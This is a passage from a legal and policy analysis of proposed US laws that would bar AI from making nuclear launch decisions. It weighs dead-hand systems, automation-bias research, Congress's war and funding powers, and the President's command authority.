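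An AI device that could veto a launch would still operate inside the launch process, so a strict reader could call it AI used for "the execution of launching." A court would seem to have better reason to accept the opposite reading, that preventing a launch is not executing one, but Slotkin's text does not settle the point. A clause in Gillibrand's bill partly resolves it by protecting the use of AI to defend weapons systems against malicious cyber activity. That clause would probably permit a veto aimed at hacked or forged orders, but perhaps not one that judged whether the President's order was wise.

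### Orders given in advance

The Soviet Union built something close to the advance-order case. Its Perimeter system, known in the West as the "Dead Hand", went into service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to surviving missiles.

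Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but Hoffman reports that they rejected it and kept the officers. Accounts differ on how free those officers would have been to refuse. They would have been underground, with no superior to ask and little information beyond the sensor data. Perimeter as built might satisfy a rule against AI making the "decision", because people made the last choice, even if they had to make it under very poor conditions for judgment. The fully automatic version would probably violate the rule.

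Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, American deterrence specialists, proposed a US counterpart in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact so much that a President might be unable to respond. They suggested an AI-based system that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces with "predetermined response decisions". They made the case again in 2024.

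The proposal met quick resistance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly favored military AI, publicly rejected it in September 2019. Luke O'Brien replied in the same outlet, War on the Rocks, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue." There are good reasons to resist it. Developers have no record of real nuclear attacks to train such a system on, so they would have to rely on simulations, and a launch based on a false alarm could not be undone. Surviving submarines could also retaliate later, so a response need not come within minutes. The best argument for the proposal is that those submarines are of limited use if nobody with authority survives to order a launch, but the procedures for passing authority to airborne commanders already address that.

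Under the Coons–Reed wording, the legal dispute is over who makes the decision when a President orders a launch in advance. The President's lawyers would say that the President decided and the machine only checks whether a condition has been met. Their opponents would answer that judging the condition is the hard part, because a false alarm is a mistake about whether an attack has happened or the leadership is dead. The opponents have the better reading, since no launch would follow until the machine found that the condition was met. But the text does not mention standing orders, and an administration that wanted such a system would have a respectable argument. Whether Congress could constitutionally forbid such an order is a separate question.

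Under the other wordings, the dispute shifts to whether the equipment is covered. A machine that fires the missiles plainly executes a launch, so Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bans would apply if the trigger were AI. A simple circuit that responded to seismic shocks and dead telephone lines might not count as AI. The 2023 bill has a less obvious gap, because if the President had chosen the targets beforehand, the system would not "select" them and so might not be an autonomous weapons system. If it did count as one, it would fail the test of meaningful human control, because no person would control when the missiles were fired.

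The Pentagon's existing standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", would not help much. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard does not mean manual control. A person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously. An order to switch on a dead hand during a crisis fits that description uncomfortably well. The Senate committee used the same standard for autonomous weapons generally, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the committee's text does not detail what that judgment would look like.

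If the ban in the Senate committee's bill is part of section 1647, as that section's heading and origin suggest, other clauses in the section could weaken it. One provides that nothing in the section prevents the "lawful use" of military capabilities, or the rapid development and deployment of AI-enabled ones in a crisis or war. The exception for lawful use is harmless, since a use that the ban forbids is not lawful. But the exception for rapid deployment is not limited to lawful uses, and an administration could cite it to deploy an automated launch system in a crisis or war, when such a system would be most dangerous. The same clause describes the section as temporary until the technology matures, but sets no date and does not specify who decides when it has matured.

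Another clause limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in certain parts of lethal targeting, including support for a "decision to engage." The section defines that decision as a determination by a human official. Read literally, the section would cover software that supports the official but might not cover software that replaces the official. A court would probably reject a reading that defeats the ban, but negotiators could remove the doubt by exempting the nuclear clause from both limits.

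### Approval under time pressure

In the rushed approval, a person makes the choice, so it complies with most of the texts. It arguably violates the Coons–Reed ban, but only because that ban forbids using AI "for the decision", and advice is in one sense used for a decision. That reading is unlikely to prevail because it would ban much of the decision support the same bill encourages.

Gillibrand's bill is harder to apply. An AI that offers a single option has arguably selected the targets in it. But the bill elsewhere lists "target recommendation" separately from target selection and provides a way to approve it, which suggests the drafters saw a difference. The bill would also make it Pentagon policy that AI may support human judgment but "may not substitute" for it. A President who approved the only option on the screen without time to examine it would come close to letting the AI substitute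 for human judgment.

How close AI advice comes to an AI decision depends on whether people really exercise judgment when a machine advises them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments that tested this with simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them without its marking. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. About two-thirds changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Accuracy fell from about 70% for first answers to about 50% for final answers.

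The study's participants were not military commanders, no lives were at stake, and the task gave them good reason to doubt their own memory. The time pressure came mainly from the brief display of the images, not from a deadline for the final choice. A President would have advisers and a far stronger reason to hesitate. But a President would also have no first impression to defend, since almost everything known about the attack would come through the warning system. The study is good evidence that people may give up a correct judgment for worthless advice, but much weaker evidence of how often a President would do so.

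Deference to AI also varies with how much people know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training can help, though a President seems unlikely to become an expert in warning software.

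People do sometimes overrule warning systems. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. His reasons for doubt came from outside the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The two independent sources in the American warning system provide a similar check. If one AI system combined them into a single assessment, the President might see a confident conclusion and never learn that the sources conflicted.

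A rule that requires only a human act would therefore be valuable in preventing a launch that nobody approved, but it would do little to prevent one that someone approved because a machine was wrong. To address the second case, a law would have to cover what the person knows and can do. Gillibrand's bill goes furthest in this direction. For approved high-consequence systems, it would require, as appropriate to the system, that the responsible person have access to the basis for significant recommendations and the "practical ability" to override them. The access requirement applies only as far as technically feasible, which is a serious limit for models whose reasoning even their developers cannot fully explain. The House committee's version of the defense bill, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, would have the Pentagon identify the commanders responsible for authorizing force. That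 would help establish who was to blame but would not give a commander more time or better information.

The Senate committee's bill would at least produce more evidence. Section 1649 would require a study of AI's effects on military skills, including overreliance and "miscalibrated confidence in system outputs", and the study would cover decision-support tools as well as weapons. Researchers could run controlled experiments or realistic simulations with and without AI, and the first report would be due a year after enactment. But the study concerns Defense Department personnel and would not have to examine how a President would respond.

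## Where Congress gets the power to regulate nuclear weapons and forces

The Constitution does not mention nuclear weapons, and it divides military power between Congress and the President without a clear boundary. Supporters of a ban on AI launch decisions therefore have to argue from Congress's general powers over the armed forces and their funding. They can also cite eighty years of statutes on nuclear weapons, a few Supreme Court cases, and the times Congress cut off funds for a military operation.

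### Powers over the armed forces

Article I gives Congress the power to "raise and support Armies", to "provide and maintain a Navy", and to make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of both. The power to make rules fits an AI ban best, because the ban would restrict how members of the armed forces use their equipment.

Congress has long used these powers to decide who may do which military job. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* (2013) lists many such laws. In 1940 Congress barred the Army from using draftees outside the Western Hemisphere, except in US territories. In 1951 it required at least four months of training before new troops went overseas, and a 1956 law barred the Navy from assigning women to combat aircraft or ships. A law allowing only a person to make a launch decision looks like another rule of this kind, since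 it sets a qualification for a military task.

The President's defenders would answer that supplying and regulating an army is different from commanding one. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote in 1850 that the President may direct the forces "placed by law at his command" and use them in whatever way he thinks most effective. On this view, Congress decides what forces the President has, and the President decides how to use them. But Taney's case did not raise the question of whether Congress could restrict that use. A stronger objection to a ban is that none of the personnel laws limited a President's own choice to fire a weapon. An AI ban would mostly regulate machinery and crews, but these carry out the President's gravest order, the order to launch nuclear weapons.

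The power to declare war adds only limited support for a ban on AI launch decisions. In 1800, in a case from the undeclared naval war with France, the Supreme Court held that Congress could authorize a limited war as well as a full one, which suggests that it can also set a war's scope. That reasoning matters most for a bill like the one Lieu and Markey introduced in 2017, which would have required a declaration of war before the United States used nuclear weapons first. A ban on AI launch decisions would matter most in retaliation, where the President's position is much stronger. In the *Prize Cases*, which upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the Court held that a President must "resist force by force" without waiting for Congress. But the ban would still let a President retaliate, so its supporters do not need the war clause and probably should not rely on it.

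The Necessary and Proper Clause offers more support for a ban. It lets Congress pass laws to carry out its own powers and those the Constitution gives to any other "Department or Officer", including the President. A launch order depends on satellites, codes and crews that Congress pays for and organizes, so Congress has a good claim to regulate how they work. One objection is that, under the same clause, a law for carrying out the President's power should help the President use it. But a ban would not hinder anything a President can do today. The objection would be stronger if an automated system could someday respond to an attack that left no one with authority alive.

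### What an appropriation requires

Article I also forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court interpreted this requirement in a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency that regulates lenders. Congress had let the bureau draw its budget each year from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap, without a new vote. Groups of payday lenders argued that this standing arrangement was not an appropriation.

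In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by seven votes to two, the argument that the Bureau's funding violated the Appropriations Clause. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation needs only to identify a source of public money and what the government may spend it on. He drew on English and colonial practice and on the first Congress, which let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves from what they collected.

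The ruling is useful for an AI ban because it requires an appropriation to have a purpose. If Congress provides money for missile warning and excludes any system that makes launch decisions, the Pentagon has no appropriation for such a system. But the case was about whether Congress had given an agency too much freedom, and the Court did not consider how far Congress may use money to restrict a President. The Court has also struck down provisions in spending laws that violated other parts of the Constitution. Congress's control of the Treasury therefore does not settle whether the launch decision belongs to the President alone.

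The Constitution limits appropriations for armies to two years, so a President has to keep returning to Congress for the Army's money. The Court noted in the same ruling that the Constitution sets no such limit for other purposes. The clause on the Navy has no two-year rule, and the Navy operates the submarines that carry much of the nuclear force. Congress could lawfully fund those submarines for decades in one act. It instead chooses to pass new defense appropriations every year, which gives it much of its bargaining power over nuclear forces.

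### Nuclear weapons under statute

Congress began regulating nuclear weapons with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control of nuclear material and weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The act let the President transfer weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary" to defend the country (The Republic of Agora, 2025). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the earlier law but kept this power, which is still in the US Code. The Energy Department has since taken over the commission's weapons work.

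Under the 1946 act, the military received nuclear weapons from the civilian commission through a procedure Congress had written. Because the President's power to hand over a warhead comes from a statute, it is hard to argue that the whole subject lies beyond legislation.

The same words can also help the President. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan 2017), a memorandum for members of Congress, notes an argument that Congress delegated power over nuclear weapons in these acts, so a President who uses the weapons acts with Congress's full approval. The phrase "for such use as he deems necessary" is about as broad as a grant can be. But Congress can narrow an earlier grant with a later statute, and an explicit ban on AI launch decisions would do that.

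These acts regulate who holds the weapons, but Congress has never limited when a President may use them, which is a harder problem for supporters. Senator William Fulbright proposed such a limit in 1972 as an amendment to the bill that became the War Powers Resolution, but it was not enacted. Executive branch lawyers can argue that decades of silence show Congress accepted the President's control. That argument would be weak once Congress passed an explicit statute, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that a history of acquiescence would necessarily outweigh one.

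The Congressional Research Service (2017) thought Congress could very likely end the production of nuclear weapons by refusing to fund it, but was less sure about laws that limit the President's power over weapons already in the arsenal. Refusing to buy an automated launch system resembles ending production, while forbidding officers to switch on a system the Pentagon has already built is closer to limiting the President's control of existing weapons. Congress would therefore have firmer legal ground if it acted before anyone built such a system.

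### When a President acts against a statute

The oldest important case is *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which also arose from the naval war with France. Congress had authorized the Navy to seize American merchant ships sailing to French ports. The President's orders also covered ships sailing from French ports, and a captain seized a ship he believed was doing so. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the President might have been able to order such seizures if Congress had not legislated. But because Congress had specified which ships the Navy could take, Marshall read the law as excluding the others, and the Court upheld damages for the ship's owners.

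Congress therefore overrode a wartime order of the Commander in Chief by implication alone. An outright ban would be a clearer case. But the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to make rules about captures at sea, so Marshall did not have to decide whether Congress could control tactics. A President's lawyers would say that the case is about prize ships and their owners and has little to do with how a commander responds to an attack.

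The usual framework for such disputes comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing private steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson, in a separate opinion, described three situations:

- **Congress has authorized the act.** The President's power is then at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
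- **Congress has not spoken.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which both branches may have power and the outcome is uncertain.
- **Congress has forbidden the act.** The President's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the President can rely only on a constitutional power that Congress may not restrict.

Congress would change the legal position most by banning AI launch decisions, which would put them in the last of these situations. At present, a President who automated the launch decision could argue that Congress had not forbidden it, since section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA only states a policy. The President might also claim authorization under the Atomic Energy Acts. After a ban, neither argument would work, and the President would have to claim an exclusive power, one that a statute cannot restrict.

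Jackson's framework does not settle which powers are exclusive. He wrote that Congress could not deprive the President of command, but also that "only Congress can provide him any army or navy to command," so both sides can quote him. The steel seizure was also a domestic matter involving private property, very different from a decision about a missile attack.

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court applied statutory limits to a President during an armed conflict. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered that military commissions try foreigners accused of terrorism. The Court ruled that the commissions were unlawful because their rules did not comply with statutes. It did not rule directly on whether Congress may restrict the Commander in Chief in wartime, though many readers took the decision as confirmation that Congress may. The case also concerned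 trials, a subject that judges know well. Supporters of exclusive presidential command power can cite *Hamdan* too, because the justices repeated a statement from 1866 that Congress cannot direct "the conduct of campaigns".

As of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service, no court had struck down a statute for intruding on the President's power as Commander in Chief, while courts had rejected several presidential claims to act beyond or against a statute. This record favors Congress, but less strongly than it might, because courts usually dismiss disputes over military operations without reaching the merits.

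### Cutting off money for military operations

Congress has also tested its power outside the courts by cutting off funds for military operations. The table lists the main cut-offs from the Vietnam era and Somalia, drawn mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia*.

| Law | What Congress refused to fund | Result |
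|---|---|---|
| Cooper–Church amendment, January 1971 | Sending US ground troops or military advisers into Cambodia, with money from "this or any other act" | The ground campaign, which ended in June 1970, did not resume, but bombing continued |
| Two spending acts, July 1973 | Combat in, over or off the shores of North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Laos or Cambodia after 15 August 1973 | The bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date |
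| State Department authorization act, October 1973 | US involvement in hostilities in the same countries, with past or future money, unless Congress specifically authorized it | US forces did not rejoin the war, but President Ford ordered evacuations in 1975 despite the limit |
| Defense appropriations act, November 1993 | Military operations in Somalia after 31 March 1994, except to protect Americans and advise the United Nations | US combat forces left by the deadline |

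The best example for Congress is from the summer of 1973. Both chambers passed an immediate ban on funding combat in Cambodia or Laos. President Nixon vetoed it on 27 June, arguing that it would damage peace talks, and the House fell 35 votes short of overriding him. Nixon then signed a version that let the bombing continue for about six more weeks. Although he wanted to keep bombing after that, he stopped when the funding ended. Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, point out that his veto message objected to the policy but raised no constitutional claim.

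The other cut-offs are less persuasive because the President had usually already decided to leave. US troops were out of Vietnam by March 1973, months before Congress cut off money for combat there. In Somalia, President Clinton had announced the same withdrawal date before Congress wrote it into law. In 2007, President Bush vetoed, partly on constitutional grounds, a spending bill that set a deadline for ending some operations in Iraq, and Congress then passed the money without a timetable. *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (Congressional Research Service, 2007) still found cut-offs much more effective than the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits military action without congressional approval. That is probably right, but the resolution set a low standard because Congress had never used it to force a President to withdraw troops.

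President Ford's evacuations in April 1975 are the clearest example of a President defying funding limits. As Saigon fell, he asked Congress to clarify that the limits allowed a rescue. While Congress was still debating, he sent 70 helicopters and 865 Marines to bring out about 1,400 Americans and 5,500 other people. His administration argued that the limits did not cover the rescue of Americans, but conceded that evacuating the others broke them. According to Barron and Lederman, this was the first time, apart from disputes over refusing to spend money, that a President had relied on the Commander in Chief power to disregard a statute while Congress was in session. But it was a humanitarian emergency that lasted hours, so it is weak evidence of whether a President could defy Congress for years to develop a weapon system.

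All of these laws decided whether American forces would fight in a place, while an AI ban would decide how they fight. William Rehnquist, the future Chief Justice, thought this difference mattered. As a Justice Department lawyer in 1971, he told senators that Congress could keep troops out of the Eastern Hemisphere but could not forbid another assault on "Hamburger Hill", a battlefield in Vietnam. An AI ban does not closely resemble either example, because it would be a general rule, written in advance for every war, and would leave the President free to order or refuse any particular strike.

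### The war with Iran

The Trump administration began the war with Iran on its own. Members of Congress objected repeatedly in 2026 but did not cut off money for it. On 23 June the Senate approved its first resolution to block military action against Iran, according to WTOP News' *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported that the House narrowly passed its second such resolution in July, while the Senate rejected a similar one. The House passed a third in September with seven Republicans in favor, but CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* noted that the earlier votes had not stopped the war.

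In July, however, House Republicans narrowly adopted a budget plan for a $95 billion package, which Ynetnews' *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package* (2026) described as covering the war and other Trump priorities. The vote began a process that would allow a later bill to pass on party lines, but it did not itself provide any money. CBS News' *House GOP advances $95 billion plan to fund Iran war* (2026) expected trouble in the Senate. Neither chamber appears to have voted on whether to ban spending on the war.

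During the Vietnam War, courts treated continued appropriations as approval of the fighting, even after Congress had repealed the resolution that authorized it. If Congress knowingly paid for an automated launch system, an administration could likewise argue that Congress had approved its use. That argument would be especially useful under the Coons–Reed ban, which yields to any other statute that provides for the use.

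### Two readings of the history

Barron and Lederman, both law professors when they wrote, examined how all three branches had treated congressional limits on military campaigns since 1789. They found that Congress had regularly regulated how the armed forces fought, sometimes during a war, and that Presidents had mostly complied or found another way to get what they wanted. The executive branch did not clearly claim a broad power to override such laws until 1950, and in their account a practice of open defiance began only after 2001. They called "unwarranted" the assumption, held by many scholars, that tradition gave the President some control over military campaigns that Congress could not limit.

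Julian Ku, another law professor, reads the more recent record differently. Barron and Lederman cite his 2006 essay *Is There an Exclusive Commander-in-Chief Power?* for the claim that every President since Nixon has considered the time limit in the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional. If so, Presidents of both parties have resisted Congress for decades, and they may have complied with other laws for political reasons. Barron and Lederman reply that the Carter administration accepted the limit and the Reagan administration only hinted at doubts. Their reply is more convincing than Ku's claim, but their broader history is less conclusive. Presidents often avoided a confrontation by reading a statute narrowly, as Ford's lawyers did, so it is hard to know how many would have obeyed a law that left no room for interpretation.

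Even Barron and Lederman accept that Congress may not put anyone other than the President in command or make a military officer independent of the President. A law requiring a second official to approve a launch would come closer to that limit than an AI ban, which gives no one a veto over the President.

The nearest precedent for an AI ban may be a 1990s proposal to bar Presidents from placing American troops under United Nations commanders. The Clinton administration objected that it interfered with the President's command. An AI ban would likewise restrict who or what a President may delegate military decisions to. Barron and Lederman acknowledge that such a law might limit the President's choice of commanders too much, but they also think Congress could presumably require commanders to be American citizens. If it can do that, it is hard to see why it could not require them to be human.

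None of this history involves a statute on the use of nuclear weapons, and some lawyers argue that the weapons' speed and destructiveness make them unlike any other. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, disagrees and compares them with covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance, two secret and urgent activities that Presidents once ran almost entirely at their own discretion. Congress now regulates how officials decide on both. He argues that these laws, along with the Supreme Court's decisions on wartime powers since 2001, have made the case for nuclear legislation stronger than it was during the Cold War. The comparison works well for rules about process, which is what an AI ban would be. It is weaker on timing, because few covert operations have to begin within ten minutes, as a nuclear launch might.

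## Whether the President's command power overrides such a law

For decades, executive branch lawyers have claimed that various military decisions fall within the President's exclusive power, though apparently not yet the use of AI in a nuclear launch. Applied to an AI ban, their argument would run as follows:

1. The Constitution makes the President Commander in Chief of the armed forces.
2. Directing those forces in war belongs to the President alone, and Congress may not interfere.
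3. Choosing who or what decides on a nuclear launch is part of directing the forces.
4. A law that forbids AI to make the launch decision is therefore void.

Most scholars accept that Congress may not take over the President's role as Commander in Chief, for instance by sending its own orders to officers in the field. They disagree about how much else the Constitution protects from Congress, and no court has decided whether that protection covers the method of deciding on a launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describes the President's launch authority as inherent in the role of Commander in Chief, so it may not need a statute. Congress can still limit that authority unless it is also exclusive to the President.

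### What the Supreme Court has decided

The best-known statement of the President's side is Chief Justice Chase's separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), which three other justices joined. Chase wrote that Congress may pass all laws essential to fighting a war, except those that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." The case concerned Lambdin Milligan, a civilian whom a military commission in Indiana tried and sentenced during the Civil War, although the ordinary courts there were open. All nine justices agreed that he had to be released.

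Chase was arguing for more congressional power, though. The majority had ruled that Congress could not have authorized the commission, and he wrote separately because he thought it could have. He mentioned the President's command only as the outer limit of Congress's broad power, and no law about a campaign was before the Court. He added that the Constitution defines neither branch's power, and he suggested that Congress's authority to govern the armed forces might extend to "protection and defence, as well as the regulation of internal administration."

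In *Hamdan*, the 2006 case on military commissions, the Court quoted another sentence from Chase's opinion. Mulligan points out that the remarks about campaigns may not have been necessary to the result in either case. If so, later courts would not have to follow them, though they might still find them persuasive. *Hamdan* also contains a footnote that favors Congress, in which Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the President may not disregard limits that Congress sets "in proper exercise of its own war powers." The footnote doesn't settle whether an AI ban would be a proper exercise of those powers.

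The President won against a statute in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). The law let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports, although the executive branch recognized no country's sovereignty over the city. The Court struck it down because the President alone decides which foreign governments and territorial claims the United States recognizes. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before let a President defy an act of Congress in foreign affairs.

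*Zivotofsky* shows that the President has some exclusive powers outside domestic government, but its reasoning applies poorly to military command. The Court relied partly on Congress having no power resembling recognition, but the Constitution gives Congress several powers over the armed forces, including the power to make rules for them. The Court also acknowledged that Congress could respond to a recognition decision it disliked, for example by refusing to confirm an ambassador. The justices did not address the Commander in Chief's powers.

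The President's lawyers can now cite broader language from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024), which concerned the criminal prosecution of a former President. Roberts, now writing for the majority, held that some presidential powers are "conclusive and preclusive", a phrase from Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case. On subjects within those powers, he wrote, "Congress cannot act" and courts cannot examine what the President does. A President therefore has absolute immunity from prosecution for using those powers.

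Roberts gave pardons, the removal of executive officers and the recognition of foreign countries as examples of exclusive presidential powers. He mentioned command of the armed forces only in a general list of presidential duties. The list also includes making treaties and appointing ambassadors, which both require the Senate's consent, so a duty is not exclusive just because it is listed. The Court did not have to decide whether a statute may regulate military command.

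The Court did extend the category in another direction, by holding that the President has exclusive power over federal investigations and prosecutions. Morrison (2025), in *All the President's Men*, stresses that Congress may not restrict this power even when a President uses it for sham investigations. If the Court put launch procedures in the same category, an AI ban would be void, however reasonable or modest it was.

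The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *The Broader Article II Implications of the Trump Immunity Ruling*, expects administrations to use the decision in disputes unrelated to prosecution. He was one of Hamdan's lawyers and is not a neutral observer, but he fairly points out that Roberts repeatedly cited Jackson's account of preclusive power in the steel seizure case and left out Jackson's warning that courts must treat such claims with caution.

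The Court has since ruled both for and against broader presidential power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that Congress may not limit the President's reasons for removing members of the Federal Trade Commission. But in a dispute over sending the National Guard to Chicago, Good Morning America reported, a majority rejected President Trump's argument that a lower court had infringed his core powers as Commander in Chief. The Guard case concerned a domestic deployment, so it offers little guidance on retaliation for a missile attack. Still, the justices have lately been more willing to expand the President's control over officials than over military force.

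### Executive branch opinions and scholars

The President's lawyers have firmer support in their own past opinions. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issues legal opinions that the executive branch treats as binding on itself. In a 1941 opinion about training British pilots, Attorney General Robert Jackson wrote that the Commander in Chief may assign "troops and equipment" in the way that best promotes the country's safety. In 1952, as a Supreme Court justice, he wrote that a President's claim to power is weakest when he acts against a statute.

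A 1996 OLC opinion is closer to the AI question. It concerned a proposed ban on placing American troops under United Nations commanders. As Mulligan quotes it, OLC concluded that Congress may not "unduly constrain or inhibit" the decisions a President thinks necessary or advisable for military missions in the field. "Unduly" implies that Congress may constrain some of those decisions. A President's lawyer could cite the opinion against an AI ban with little adaptation, but would still have to show that barring one kind of delegate unduly constrains the President.

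OLC went much further in a memorandum soon after the attacks of September 2001. John Yoo, then a deputy in the office, concluded that the President alone decides the "method, timing, and nature of the response" to a terrorist threat. By that reasoning, an AI ban fails if "method" includes the choice between a human and a machine. In January 2009 the Justice Department stated that some of OLC's positions from that period did not necessarily reflect its current views, although OLC had not withdrawn this memorandum. Scholars have never agreed that the memorandum describes the law correctly, and a court would probably give it little weight.

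Yoo's academic work is less helpful to an administration that wants to buy an automated system. In a 1996 article, he argued that the framers meant to encourage presidential initiative in war, and that Congress would play its part through funding and impeachment. On that view, a President would face few restrictions on using the forces Congress had funded, but Congress could refuse to fund the system.

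In the 1980s, Robert Turner made the argument that applies most directly to nuclear weapons. He reasoned that if Congress cannot order a unit from one hill to another during a battle, it cannot tell a President defending the country which weapons in the arsenal to use. Saikrishna Prakash wrote in 2005 that support for exclusive presidential control of battlefield movements was close to universal, but remarked that "there is nothing obvious about it." One can also accept that Congress may not direct troop movements in battle and still believe that it may set general rules about weapons. An essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, for example, treats control over the use of force as a shared power, even for nuclear weapons.

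The claim that only the President may direct forces is therefore sound for specific orders in a particular battle, but much more doubtful when a President's lawyers extend it to every general rule about how the military operates.

### Whether choosing the decider is part of command

Even a court that accepted that the President has broad exclusive power over military campaigns would have to decide whether an AI ban interfered with it. The President could still decide whether and when to launch, and choose the targets and weapons. Turner's argument is about a law that takes a weapon away from a President under attack, whereas an AI ban would remove only one way of reaching the decision to fire.

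Such a law may also protect the President's authority. If the Pentagon installed software that could launch missiles based on its own assessment of a warning, the software might start a nuclear war that the President would have refused to start. Barring the Secretary of Defense from fielding it would keep the decision with the President, whom the Constitution puts in command. This argument is strongest when the system acts without the President's approval, as it would if officials had built it badly or exceeded their instructions.

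The argument that such a law protects the President's power to decide is weaker when the President wants the system. Commanders delegate, and a President could say that setting the conditions for an automatic launch was a presidential decision like any other. Congress would then be restricting the President's choice to preserve the President's power to choose, which sounds paternalistic. But Congress already regulates which people may do which military jobs, and there is less reason to give military authority to a machine than to an officer. An officer owes obedience to the President and can be court-martialed, while a program cannot be held responsible for anything.

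The more serious objection is that the ban might remove the only means of prompt retaliation, an automated system, if an attack killed the President and every successor or cut them off from the forces. The President's lawyers would add that the Supreme Court has recognized the President's duty to meet force with force, so the ban restricts the President where the command power is strongest.

This objection has merit but applies to few cases, because the ban would not affect airborne commanders who had authority to act or submarines that could retaliate later. The President would lose a useful option only if no authorized person could give an order, or if the President thought an enemy would attack unless it expected an automatic response.

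The second possibility concerns deterrence in peacetime more than command in battle. Congress decides every year whether deterrence requires a new missile or bomber, and it may disagree with the President. A court sympathetic to the President could also leave the ban in force generally but refuse to apply it to retaliation after the leadership's death. That would limit Congress much less than striking down the whole law.

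### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

President Eisenhower dealt with the same danger by authorizing people in advance to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, traces the practice to the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons in air defense. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorization, which officials spent the next three years turning into detailed instructions for senior commanders, including those leading the Strategic Air Command and US forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

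The instructions let these commanders use nuclear weapons if a nuclear or conventional attack was under way and there was no time or means to reach the President. For example, if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have responded with nuclear ones. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the President or someone entitled to act in the President's place.

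Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions himself. He wanted no officer to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation," and he said that giving it to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out." Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, reproduces a version in which the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets.

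These records are good evidence that Presidents regarded advance authority as theirs to give. Wellerstein (2020), in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, quotes a formal statement of this view from the mid-1950s, which said that any authorization given in advance "will be determined by the President." The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seemed to have continued Eisenhower's instructions, and that according to some sources parts of the practice still existed when the files came out in 1998. An administration defending an automated system could argue that it was delegating authority as Eisenhower did, but to a machine instead of military commanders.

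But Congress may still have the power to regulate a decision that a President treats as a matter of command. Eisenhower was not defying a statute, and he could claim that the Atomic Energy Act authorized the arrangement. The executive branch also cannot easily argue that Congress accepted the practice by staying silent, because the instructions were secret and their existence became public only in the early 1980s.

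The instructions also relied on the commander to judge whether a major attack was happening and whether the President was out of reach. An automated system would remove that human judgment. Eisenhower accepted the risk partly because he trusted a handful of officers to understand what he wanted. He feared a launch by accident or misinformation, and much the same fear lies behind the AI ban.

A law against all advance delegation would conflict with an established presidential practice, but a ban on delegating to machines would not, as long as it made clear that a President may still delegate to people.

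### Three possible laws

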